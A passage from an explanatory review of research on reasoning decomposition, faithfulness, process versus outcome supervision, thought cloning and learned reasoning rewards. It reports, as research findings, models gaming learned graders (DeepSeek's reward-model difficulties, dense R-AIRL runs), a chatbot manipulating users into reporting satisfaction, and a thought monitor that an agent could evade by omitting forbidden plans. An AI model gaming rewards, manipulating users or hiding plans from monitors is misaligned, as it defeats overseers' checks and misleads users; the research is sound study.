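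The gains are large, but some of the tests were small. For example, correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use a long paper, which models of that period did badly. Putting as much of the paper as possible into a single prompt gave only 69% on the first task and 30% on the second. Current models handle long documents much better, so splitting the task for this purpose would probably help less today.

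Splitting a question well doesn't guarantee a good combined answer either. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues that a model got wrong about 40% of the questions for which it could answer every subquestion.

### Steps that people use and steps that work

The placebo task also shows that the steps people use may not be the ones that help a machine. Reppert and colleagues first wrote down how they themselves decided whether a trial had used a placebo. They looked for the groups in the trial and checked whether one received a placebo. They also noticed that evidence was scattered through the paper, so they added a step for answering the same question from each paragraph and combining the answers.

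The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph questions. Whenever the other part of the program found a placebo group, it also flagged that participants might have guessed their group, so it returned no clear verdict. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, nearly as high as the full program, though it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

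On the task about trial participants, one of the most useful steps was something no human reader would do. For each paragraph, the program measured how strongly the model expected the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has t tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

exp((1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the paragraph and the earlier tokens. This is a kind of average probability. Suppose it is 0.9 for a paragraph about funding and 0.3 for one about people who dropped out. The program keeps the paragraph about dropouts, because the model finds it less plausible that the answer is missing there. This change alone raised accuracy at listing trial groups from 55% to 78%. A more human step, which looked over the chosen paragraphs together and discarded the unnecessary ones, then lowered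 it to 70%.

An engineer who wants an accurate program should keep whichever steps score best, but one who wants it to decide as a doctor would has a reason to keep the doctor's steps even if they score worse. Both programs can be inspectable, because a reader can understand a step like "check every paragraph for whether there was a placebo" even if they would never read a paper that way.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

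In these programs, people decided how to split the reasoning into steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a language model write its own subquestions. They tested whether this made its reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written steps better reflected the computation behind the answer.

The experiments compared three methods. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. In the second method, it writes and answers subquestions in a single context, where it can see the original question throughout. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, one call contains only "When was the band The Shins formed?"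 and returns 1996. Another returns 2004 for Paramore. A final call contains the original question and both dates, and returns yes.

If a user adds "I think the answer is no", the calls that supply the dates don't include this remark. If the model did all the reasoning in a single context, the remark could affect every line it writes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the methods on 1,200 questions from four collections. To test whether the model used its written steps, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there and checked whether the final answer changed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when a user suggested a wrong answer.

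| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions in one context made the final answer depend more on the text and barely reduced accuracy. But it didn't protect the model against a user's suggestion, which lowered accuracy even more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Separating the contexts more than halved this loss but didn't remove it, because the call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer both still include the suggestion.

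Factored decomposition, which used separate contexts, scored 4.2 percentage points lower than chain of thought, which means it gave about 30% more wrong answers. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw examples and answered without any written reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain of thought's improvement. Some of its errors resembled those in the relay. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, then repeated it without fixing it.

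Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are indirect, because they could not observe the model's actual reasoning. If changing a step changes the answer, the answer must depend on that step to some extent, but the model may also have used information it never wrote down. They tested only one model, and they left open whether training a model to split questions would reduce the drawbacks of splitting them.

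### A million steps without an error

Errors accumulate as the number of steps grows. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without error in 90% of attempts, but completes 10,000 steps without error in fewer than one attempt in 20,000.

Small steps make it cheap to repeat each one and take a vote. Suppose a program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If only two answers ever come up, the right one wins with probability

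1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 0.99 and k is 4, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in 100 million steps. A chain of a million steps then has roughly a 99% chance of containing no errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, a language model was given the current position and the previous move, and chose one move. The program discarded badly formatted or overlong replies and took a vote among the rest. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

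This is impressive evidence that a very long chain of small steps can be reliable. However, the instructions for each call included a rule for choosing the next move, so the model didn't have to work out how to split the puzzle. Voting also corrects only errors that vary from call to call. If Ana mistakenly asks about 200 miles, every copy of Ben will answer £30, and voting won't catch the mistake.

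### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company Conjecture proposed to base AI safety on human-like steps. It planned to build systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, as a step towards solving the wider problem of aligning AI. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of human thought rather than the brain's neurons, and either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step. Engineers would minimise the use of computation they did not understand, which Conjecture called "Magic", and keep track of where it remained. They would also keep the system within the range of human ability, where people have experience using laws and institutions to deal with mistakes. As a test, these systems should be able to replace the people in any organisation without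 greatly changing how it behaves.

The proposal lacks a method. To copy what makes people good at chess, engineers need to know what it is, and players' moves and spoken reports don't fully reveal it. Conjecture deliberately withheld most technical details because it feared helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. Readers asked for a concrete research path, and one described the proposal as more a list of desirable properties than a research agenda. Others doubted that it could compete. Conjecture expected a slower path to general AI, and compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker than the later self-taught AlphaZero.

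The plan soon became more like ordinary software engineering. In July 2023, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* described libraries of components for human-level tasks, each using a language model only where necessary, with a person overseeing the whole. Users would be able to read and edit the steps. By December 2024 the company was using the name "Cognitive Software" and had published a roadmap for it. Neither of the 2023 documents reports an experiment, so they give no evidence that such a system would reason as people do or stay within human limits. The idea of building editable workflows from small components has held up better, but it does not depend on copying human thought.

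### Is finding the split the hard part?

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued that schemes like Christiano's assume away the main difficulty. He said that people are bad at finding ways to divide a new problem into parts that can be worked on with little communication, and that if a general method for doing so existed, companies would already be making a great deal of money from it. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of intuitions.

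In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows what contracts can do. A business owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract, because neither person in the pair knows which of their own facts the other needs. An engineer with experience of ten-person teams made a similar point. He or she said the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and nobody would notice if each person understood only one part.

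Wentworth saw the relay as confirmation. A player had told him that progress rarely built up and that eventually somebody, often the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone. But a researcher more hopeful about Christiano's scheme had also predicted difficulty before anyone played. This researcher estimated that one proposed problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay, and expected 30-minute turns to work better. The failure of ten-minute turns is therefore weak evidence against the scheme as a whole.

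Critics of the argument pointed out that production lines and markets divide work successfully, and groups often achieve what no individual could. Wentworth accepted that many problems can be split well, but objected that a general method for aligning AI would have to split nearly every problem, and that one part nobody can split may be enough to make the method fail.

Another reply is that companies are inefficient because their members want different things, whereas copies of one model could all work towards the same goal. Wentworth thought that well-meaning people have most of the same problems, because the main obstacle is getting information to whoever needs it. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved most of this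 time by charging each person a fee in proportion to the risk they took, so everyone knew how much a risk mattered to the others.

Wentworth was more receptive to the point that copies of a model need to learn a way of working together only once, whereas every new employee at a company has to learn it. The players in the relay had almost no time to develop one, although they had begun to label their notes and write down next steps.

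A tree with enough workers could also avoid relying on one split. Ana could send her whole question to several people, let each divide it differently, and ask others to criticise the results. If one used 400 miles and another 200, she would look again and remember the journey home. Wentworth replied that the person at the top must still be able to recognise the better argument. Ana can do this easily, but a patient who receives two conflicting accounts of a rare disease may not know enough to choose between them, or to choose an expert who can.

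The experiments support Wentworth's view that splitting the problem is the hard part. In Ought's test with film reviews, judges missed gaps between claims and subclaims, and both the relay players and Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model struggled to write tasks that someone else could do alone. Working in small steps went well in the placebo program and the Towers of Hanoi, where people had already supplied the split. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that most of their model's own splits were sensible, even though it had no special training in writing them. This suggests that models can learn to split problems, but the questions were short, so it doesn't show that a model could divide a research problem.

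## Training models on human thoughts and step-by-step grades

Engineers can train a model to write its own steps as a person would, instead of dividing up the task in advance. They can give it examples of human thoughts to copy, or have people grade its steps.

### MIRI's thought-annotated stories

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered to pay writers for stories annotated with the thoughts behind them. It hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them more understandable. For the Visible Thoughts Project it chose text adventures, in which a player types actions and a dungeon master describes what happens next. Language models already wrote good English paragraphs, and MIRI expected that an introspective author could explain why a story should continue a particular way.

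In MIRI's sample story, a new student at a magical academy hears a shout. In the written thoughts, the dungeon master notes that the shout comes from Morven, a Fire mage who has just met someone's reanimated corpse, and that the student's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the corpse. The dungeon master also notes that the shout is meant to introduce the plot. After these thoughts, Lior tells the student who is shouting and worries aloud that the academy will catch fire. Writers put reasoning about the plot in round brackets and facts worth remembering in square brackets, and left reasoning about the fictional world unmarked.

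Each step would have about 250 words of thoughts, followed by about 50 words for the player to read. A full story, or run, would have about 1,000 steps and take a skilled author roughly two months. MIRI wanted about 100 runs, which it estimated at 30 million words and 20 author-years. It set aside $1.2 million, with $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for another hundred.

MIRI planned to train a model in two modes. In the first, the model would predict the dungeon master's next thought from the story and thoughts so far. In the second, it would write the next passage from the same history plus the new thought. If this worked, an observer could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going, and change the story by editing the thoughts.

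One reader objected that the thoughts might have no effect on the story, because a model could predict the two by unrelated mechanisms. Another pointed out that the order matters, because a thought written after a passage can only rationalise it. MIRI's plan put the main thoughts first, so the passage could depend on them, but the second mode could also see the story so far and might ignore the new thought. If someone edited the thought to say that Morven has found a lost cat, and a zombie still turned up in the dining hall, that would show the thought had no effect on the passage. MIRI intended to try such edits, but neither of its two project pages reports a trained model.

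Even a model that used every thought would leave some choices unexplained. In an example from MIRI's guidelines for writers, the thoughts establish that a magical creature will appear in a forest, but only the passage specifies a centaur. The guidelines don't require the dungeon master to justify every detail. Writers also had to compose their thoughts for a reader, so the thoughts are Level 3 reports on Ericsson and Simon's scale. A model trained on them might learn how authors explain their stories, which could differ from how they invent them.

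Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for plans that rely on AI having human-like thoughts, but wanted evidence about them quickly. MIRI had already tried to build the dataset privately and found the work too slow. By March 2023 it had replaced the $20,000 prizes with $10 per step, which came to about half the old prize for a full run. MIRI shut the project down on 31 May 2024 according to the announcement, or 31 May 2023 according to the guidelines. The later date is more likely, because the guidelines also include a notice from October 2023 that MIRI was no longer recruiting new writers.

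### Copying thoughts along with actions

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy a demonstrator's actions. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to copy the thought that went with each action as well. Their agent has two neural networks:

- The **Thought Generator** takes in the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought, such as "open red door to explore".
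- The **Action Generator** takes in the mission, what the agent has seen and the new thought, and picks an action, such as turning left.

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a joint loss, summed over every moment of every demonstration:

loss = −α log P(thought) − log P(action)

Each P is the probability that a network assigns to the demonstrator's thought or action. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so errors in thoughts count twice as much as errors in actions. If the agent is certain of the right action but gives the right thought a probability of 0.5, the loss is 2 × −ln 0.5, or about 1.39. Training therefore keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrator's thought even when its action is correct.

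Hu and Clune tested the agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with locked doors and coloured objects. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and receives missions in English, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. Thought cloning learned faster than behavioural cloning and finished with a higher success rate. It also beat a nearly identical network that they trained without the thought part of the loss, so the network's extra size does not explain the gain. The advantage over behavioural cloning grew as missions became longer or more complicated than those in training.

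Hu and Clune also replaced the agent's thoughts with correct ones, and it then solved nearly all the missions, including the hardest. This is good evidence that the agent's thoughts guided its actions. It also suggests that most failures came from choosing the wrong plan rather than carrying out a good one badly.

The researchers also used the thoughts to debug the agent. An early version kept switching between wrong plans, and they found out why by reading its thoughts. It had always acted on correct thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. They fixed this by gradually replacing the correct thoughts with the agent's own.

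In a safety test, a monitor halted the agent whenever it stated a forbidden action in its thoughts. Hu and Clune tried forbidding three things: touching anything red, picking up a ball, and picking up the object that the agent's mission required. They added these rules after training, without changing the networks. Halting prevented almost all violations, even of the third rule, which forbade what the agent had learned to do. It worked because the agent nearly always stated an action in its thoughts before taking it, except when just moving around. But this agent had no incentive to leave a forbidden plan out of its thoughts.

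Although the paper's subtitle mentions imitating human thinking, the thoughts came from a hand-written program that solved the mazes. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal states into short sentences to produce a million demonstrations. The agent therefore learned from an accurate record of what produced each action, which nobody has for a person. Hu and Clune added random thoughts and actions to imitate noise, but the gaps in human speech aren't random, because people tend to leave out the steps they do automatically. They hoped to move on to online videos of people talking while they play games. Success with those would be much stronger evidence that a machine can learn from real human thinking.

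### A right answer from wrong steps

Grades avoid the need for a recording of anyone's thoughts, because a person only has to judge what the model has written. An example from Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, shows what grading each step can add to grading the answer. A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin. The four must include English and at least one maths course. A language model counted the possible programmes like this:

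| Step | What the model counted | Model's count | What it should have counted | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, algebra, geometry and one of the other three | 3 | The same | 3 |
| 2 | English, algebra, "another math course" and one of the other three | 3 | English, algebra and two of the other three | 3 |
| 3 | English, geometry, "another math course" and one of the other three | 3 | English, geometry and two of the other three | 3 |
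| 4 | The total | 9 | The total | 9 |

Step 2 is wrong because the only maths course besides algebra is geometry, so the model counts the programmes from step 1 again and misses those with algebra but no geometry. The total is right only because there are as many ways to choose two courses from three as to choose one. If the list also included music, the model's method would give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, but the correct total is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16.

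Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks. Under process supervision, a person who reads it should mark step 2 as the first mistake.

### The early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. One model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Human raters then checked the steps in solutions with correct final answers.

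| | Trained on right answers | Trained on human-written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Right answers with at least one wrong step | 19.8% | 11.4% |

The models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained only on answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to correct answers. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The figures in the second row fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters rejected it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rejection is enough. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but the model trained on human-written steps did better by either standard.

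Some of these mistakes make a solution hard to follow without affecting the arithmetic. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled this to get the right answer for two days.

Uesato and colleagues also trained graders, usually called reward models, to score solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds, outcome reward models and process reward models. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a complete solution, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and estimates the probability that the next step is right. To train their process reward model,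 Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

Surprisingly, their outcome grader also learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggested that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, but warned that this might hold only in maths. In other subjects, a bad step may help produce a highly rated result, as when a chatbot manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

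Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried process supervision on a much larger scale at OpenAI, using competition problems from the MATH dataset and models based on GPT-4. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative step. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the labels were for solutions that the current version of the grader rated highly but that had wrong final answers. The researchers chose these because the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

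The grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives each step. If it gave the four steps about courses 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the solution would score less than 0.01, while a solution with four steps at 0.95 would score 0.81. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, because each extra step lowers the score.

To test the process grader, Lightman and colleagues had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The solution the grader scored highest had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome grader did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. They also tested both graders on recent physics, chemistry and maths exam questions that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions to each. The process grader chose a right answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome grader 63.8%, compared with 61.3% for taking the most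 common answer.

The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They trained every small grader on the same solutions, labeled by the large process grader, and step labels still worked best. Uesato and colleagues had used far fewer step labels, and Lightman and colleagues thought this was why they had found little difference in accuracy. That is plausible because the advantage of step labels grew with the amount of data.

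Lightman and colleagues judged each chosen solution only by its final answer, so they did not measure whether its steps were correct or easy to read. They also used the grader only to choose between solutions, and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) nevertheless presented process supervision as directly training a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". That may well happen if a grader supplies the reward during training, but this experiment didn't test it. It did show that a method people expected to be safer could also be more accurate, at least in maths, even though safety measures often reduce performance.

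A grader can also accept steps that a careful person would reject. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model counted five ways for both bags to end up with one ball of each colour again, one way for each colour Alice could move, and the grader accepted this step. The correct count is ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

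### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without grading its reasoning steps or first showing it worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

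For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. The training method then compares each solution's reward r with those of the whole group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 solutions to the problem about courses use the right format and four of them reach the correct answer, 9. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each solution with the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training then makes every step of the four solutions more likely, even if some of them counted the same programmes twice. Double counting will usually fail over many problems, so training should eventually discourage it, but only if the problems include cases where it gives a wrong answer.

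DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and reported three difficulties:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A model trained against a learned grader finds ways to get high scores without reasoning well. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

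DeepSeek still found step graders useful for ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. It did not claim that its failures ruled the method out. Its results show that a model can learn to reason well without step grades when a program can check its answers. For tasks that a program can't check, such as writing, DeepSeek used human examples and only a short period of reinforcement learning.

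### Step grades without human graders

Researchers have kept working on step-level grading, mostly by looking for cheaper ways to label steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method called Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues a solution many times from the step being graded, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Some researchers use a tree search to choose which steps to continue from.

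This removes the need for human labels but brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. In the problem about courses, a continuation that accepts the count of 3 from step 2 can easily reach 9, so the faulty step may get a high score. People who label steps can see that the model counted some programmes twice.

Step graders are also used beyond maths, for agents that carry out tasks through a series of actions. It is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have to estimate its value from how the task turns out. The resulting grades may help an agent succeed, but they don't measure whether a person would approve of each action.

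*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that existing process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, usually failed to generalise to maths problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These graders did worse than language models asked to criticise a solution step by step.

Some researchers now use formal verification tools to label the training data for a step grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead replaces the learned grader with a program, on the grounds that learned graders are opaque and easy to game. The program checks that each step's inputs and outputs meet their declared requirements. This check is harder to fool, but it covers only what someone has specified. For example, a rule that step 2 must return a whole number would accept the model's 3.

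### Human-written and model-written examples

DeepSeek chose not to start R1-Zero on human examples because it thought that copying people would limit a model to what people can do, and that written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) had already raised the first concern, and also noted that human annotation is expensive and that people's reasoning is unlike the text a model would write itself.

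*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 20 long traces from a reasoning model were enough to make a base model reason in the same extended way. Traces written by human annotators did not work as well, even after several rounds of editing and guidance on structure.

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on solutions written by people and on solutions written by a larger model. They kept the larger model's right and wrong answers in separate sets. In some experiments they also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions. Some of their results were:

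| Model and test | Human-written | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers | Human-written, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, school maths | 29% | 38% | 40% | not tested |
| Llama 8B, school maths | 39% | 58% | 59% | not tested |
| Gemma 9B, competition maths | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Qwen 1.5B, programming | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

The models learned more from a larger model's solutions with wrong answers than from people's correct solutions. One reason is that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten such solutions from the larger model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Correct steps still matter, though. When they trained Gemma 2B on solutions that were flawed throughout, it scored 8% on competition maths, compared with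 17% after training on human solutions.

Chandra and colleagues' other explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. The gains from paraphrasing partly support this. But on competition maths, paraphrasing made the solutions only slightly more predictable to the model, reducing a standard measure of surprise from 4.00 to 3.87. The larger model may also have made the solutions clearer, despite instructions not to add details. *Hint Tuning* (2026) separately supports the explanation, finding that models learned better from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

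All these comparisons measure how often the trained model gets the right answer. They give engineers who want accuracy good reason to prefer model-written examples, but they are little evidence of whether a model could learn to think as people do. The human examples that Chandra and colleagues used were finished solutions, which leave out the dead ends and changes of plan that a think-aloud protocol would record. A model trained on think-aloud recordings might do better or worse. Researchers have also tried to infer a reward from expert solutions instead of training a model to copy them.

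### When the best traces are hard to read

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) fine-tuned four models on four kinds of reasoning trace, all paired with correct solutions: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and verifiable traces generated by a program. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but users rated those traces the least interpretable.

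R1's traces already improved on R1-Zero's, which were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite thousands more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten traces and, during reinforcement learning, added a reward for the share of words in the right language.

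The language reward slightly reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning on the rewritten traces alone, the new model scored 59.0% on the maths competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Further training raised the score to 79.8% in the finished R1. A more readable model can therefore be just as accurate, but because R1 also had extra training, comparing the two models doesn't show how much readability itself affects accuracy.

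DeepSeek rewrote the traces mainly because users found first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It acknowledged that this style might also lead users to trust the model too much, and that the style reflected DeepSeek's design choices rather than human-like intelligence. A model that writes "wait, let me check that" has learned to write like someone checking their work, but tests of faithfulness are needed to determine whether it has checked anything.

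## Learning a reward for reasoning from expert examples

Fine-tuning on a worked solution pushes a model towards the expert's exact words. If the expert wrote "half of 48 is 24", training makes that phrase more likely and "48 ÷ 2 = 24" less likely, although both are right. The training also doesn't cover how to continue from steps that no expert wrote, including the model's own mistakes. Some researchers therefore infer a reward function for reasoning from expert solutions, use it to score the model's own solutions, and train the model on those scores.

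The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that copying expert examples may make a model more accurate on familiar kinds of question without teaching it to reason well about others, whereas a reward lets the model search for good solutions itself. Engineers can also combine a learned reward with other rewards. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of adding a penalty for redundant steps, so that a model can learn from a long-winded expert without becoming long-winded.

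Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is impractical for this because it requires a sum over every text the model could write. Adversarial IRL avoids the sum by training the model and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to distinguish expert text from the model's text, and the model learns to write text that the classifier classifies as expert. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers established the approach on control problems and then adapted it to small language models, before training for extended reasoning became common.

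### How R-AIRL works

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, applied adversarial IRL to the reasoning of larger models. They revised the method in 2026 and named it R-AIRL, for Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning.

Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 6 rolls, sells 50 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. The expert's solution is 12 × 6 = 72, then 72 − 50 = 22, then 22 ÷ 2 = 11 bags. One round of training goes like this:

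1. The model writes eight solutions of its own.
2. A program sorts the solutions. The positive set contains the expert's solution and any of the model's that also end in 11. The negative set contains the model's other solutions, along with damaged copies of the expert's. For example, a damaged copy might say 72 + 50 = 22 and still end in 11.
3. The classifier trains on a balanced mixture of new and recent solutions from both sets. It is a language model with a new output layer, which gives a probability D at each token that the text so far belongs to the positive set.
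4. The program turns each D into a reward, log D − log(1 − D).
5. The model trains on these rewards, after the program has compared them across its solutions to the same problem.

The classifier trains for 250 steps before the model starts training against it, then gets three updates for each model update. With too few updates, it can't keep up as the model changes, and its rewards become noisy and easy to exploit.

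The reward formula has a simple meaning. If a piece of text has probability p among positive solutions and q among negative ones, an ideal classifier gives D = p/(p + q), and the reward works out as log(p/q). Text that is equally common in both sets earns nothing. Suppose the model multiplies by 2 at the end when it should divide:

| Step | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 6 = 72 rolls | 0.9 | 2.20 |
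| 72 − 50 = 22 left | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 22 × 2 = 44 bags | 0.2 | −1.39 |

The first two steps each look nine times as typical of positive solutions as of negative ones, while the third looks four times as typical of negative ones. This sharp drop suggests that the error is in the third step. The three rewards average 1.00. A solution with D = 0.8 at every step averages 1.39, so a program choosing between the two by average reward would pick that one.

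Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. The sparse version gives a single reward at the end. The dense version scores every token and the interval version scores stretches of 15 tokens, so only these two can be used to single out a step in the reasoning.

### What the learned reward achieved

They trained three models on school maths problems (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The figures below are the percentages of test questions each model answered correctly. The last column gives the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer.

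| Test and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
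| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows. The gains on GSM8K were about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains were around two points, about the size of the margins of error. The GSM8K comparison may also overstate R-AIRL's advantage, because the fine-tuned models were trained on human-written solutions, and Chandra and colleagues found that small models learn less from human-written solutions than from model-written ones.

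Dense rewards were the least reliable and beat fine-tuning in only four rows. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K with dense rewards, compared with 85.8% with sparse rewards. In some runs, the model learned to get a higher reward from the classifier without becoming more accurate on new questions. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the classifier's mistakes.

The reward was also useful after training. When a model wrote 16 solutions to each question and the reward picked one, accuracy was higher than with a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the model that dense rewards had damaged, and raised its accuracy to only 55.7%. Taking the most common answer was often competitive. With 16 solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, this voting method gained 15.6 points, while the learned rewards gained between 8 and 11. The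 reward had a clearer advantage with two solutions, where voting can't settle a disagreement.

A reward learned on one subject also helped choose between solutions in another. Fanconi and colleagues tried 18 combinations of reward and test, 12 of which crossed subjects, and accuracy rose in all of them. This suggests that the classifier had learned something more general than the facts of one field. It could have learned which steps follow from earlier ones, or how models tend to write when they are getting something wrong.

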